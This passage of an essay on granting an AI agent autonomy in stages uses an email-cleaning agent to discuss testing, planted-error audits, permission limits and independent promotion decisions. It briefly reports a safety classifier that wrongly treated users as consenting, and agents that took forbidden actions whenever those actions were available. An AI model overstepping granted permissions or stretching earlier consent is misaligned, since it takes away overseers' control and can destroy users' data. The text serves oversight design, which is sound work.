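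In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In some of these cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Software can therefore also apply permission given for one purpose to another, even when its developers have instructed it to be strict.

### When to move up a stage

Suppose the owner from the redesigned trial now approves each deletion, and the software moves approved messages to a holding folder. She is considering letting the agent clear newsletters without asking her.

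She should test the agent under the conditions of the next stage. She has seen how it behaves when it waits for her, but now it would work for hours while she does something else. She could run it in shadow mode and check a sample of the newsletters it would have removed. Feng and colleagues propose a related method, in which testers first let an agent work alone and then add human help until it reaches a required success rate. The least help it needs to reach that rate indicates its level of autonomy. They describe the method for standard test tasks, but an owner would learn more by using her own mail.

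She also needs to know what share of errors she would catch in her new role. She would look through the holding folder once a week instead of judging each proposal, so a colleague should plant wrongly removed messages there. The share she catches also helps correct her recorded error rate, which leaves out the errors she missed. If she has recorded errors in 0.2% of actions and catches 20% of planted ones, the agent's true error rate is probably nearer 1% (0.2% ÷ 0.2), assuming the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

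Some actions should stay restricted at every stage. The agent can move newsletters freely because she can restore them, but permanent deletion and sending mail still need her approval. The account's permissions should enforce these limits, because compaction can remove a typed instruction. This criterion has the best experimental support, since the agents that Ying and colleagues tested overstepped only when a forbidden action was available to them.

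She should practice withdrawing the new permission before she needs to. She could withdraw it for a day and sort the newsletters herself, which would show whether the control works and whether she can still do the job. She should also decide in advance what will send the agent back a stage, such as one lost contract, and she should include updates to the agent. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would lapse if the agent's model, tools or surroundings changed, though renewal could be quick after a minor update.

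Finally, someone other than the daily user should decide whether to promote the agent, because the daily user has grown used to approving and gains the most convenience from a promotion. Feng and colleagues suggest that government agencies, non-profit organisations or companies could issue the certificates. For an inbox, the decision could go to a colleague who sees the test results and gains nothing from the promotion. This recommendation rests more on argument than on evidence. An outsider may know little about the work, and California's regulator itself allowed driverless freeway trips before it restricted them.

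### The cost of moving too slowly

Widening an agent's authority in stages takes time, which delays the benefits of a useful system. Waymo estimates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over about 270 million miles, or roughly three fewer per million miles (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). If the estimate is right, and human drivers cover the miles that Waymo's cars would have driven, an unnecessary delay leads to about three more injury crashes per million miles.

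That is a reason to keep each restriction narrow. California stopped the freeway trips but left the city service running, which preserved most of the benefit. An agent's owner can likewise give it more authority over newsletters but not over contracts, instead of setting one level of authority for all its work.

Waiting to widen an agent's authority prolongs supervision but can also weaken it. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, and an owner who approves harmless deletions for another year may also become less likely to notice a harmful one. This is another reason to take seriously Anthropic's argument that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle.

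At the earlier rates for the inbox (one wrong proposal in 1,000, with 80% of the errors caught), checking 50 proposals a day takes her about 35 hours over 250 working days and prevents about ten wrong deletions. This saves 100 hours of repair work if each deletion would take ten hours to fix, but only 50 minutes if she can find and restore each message from the holding folder in five minutes.
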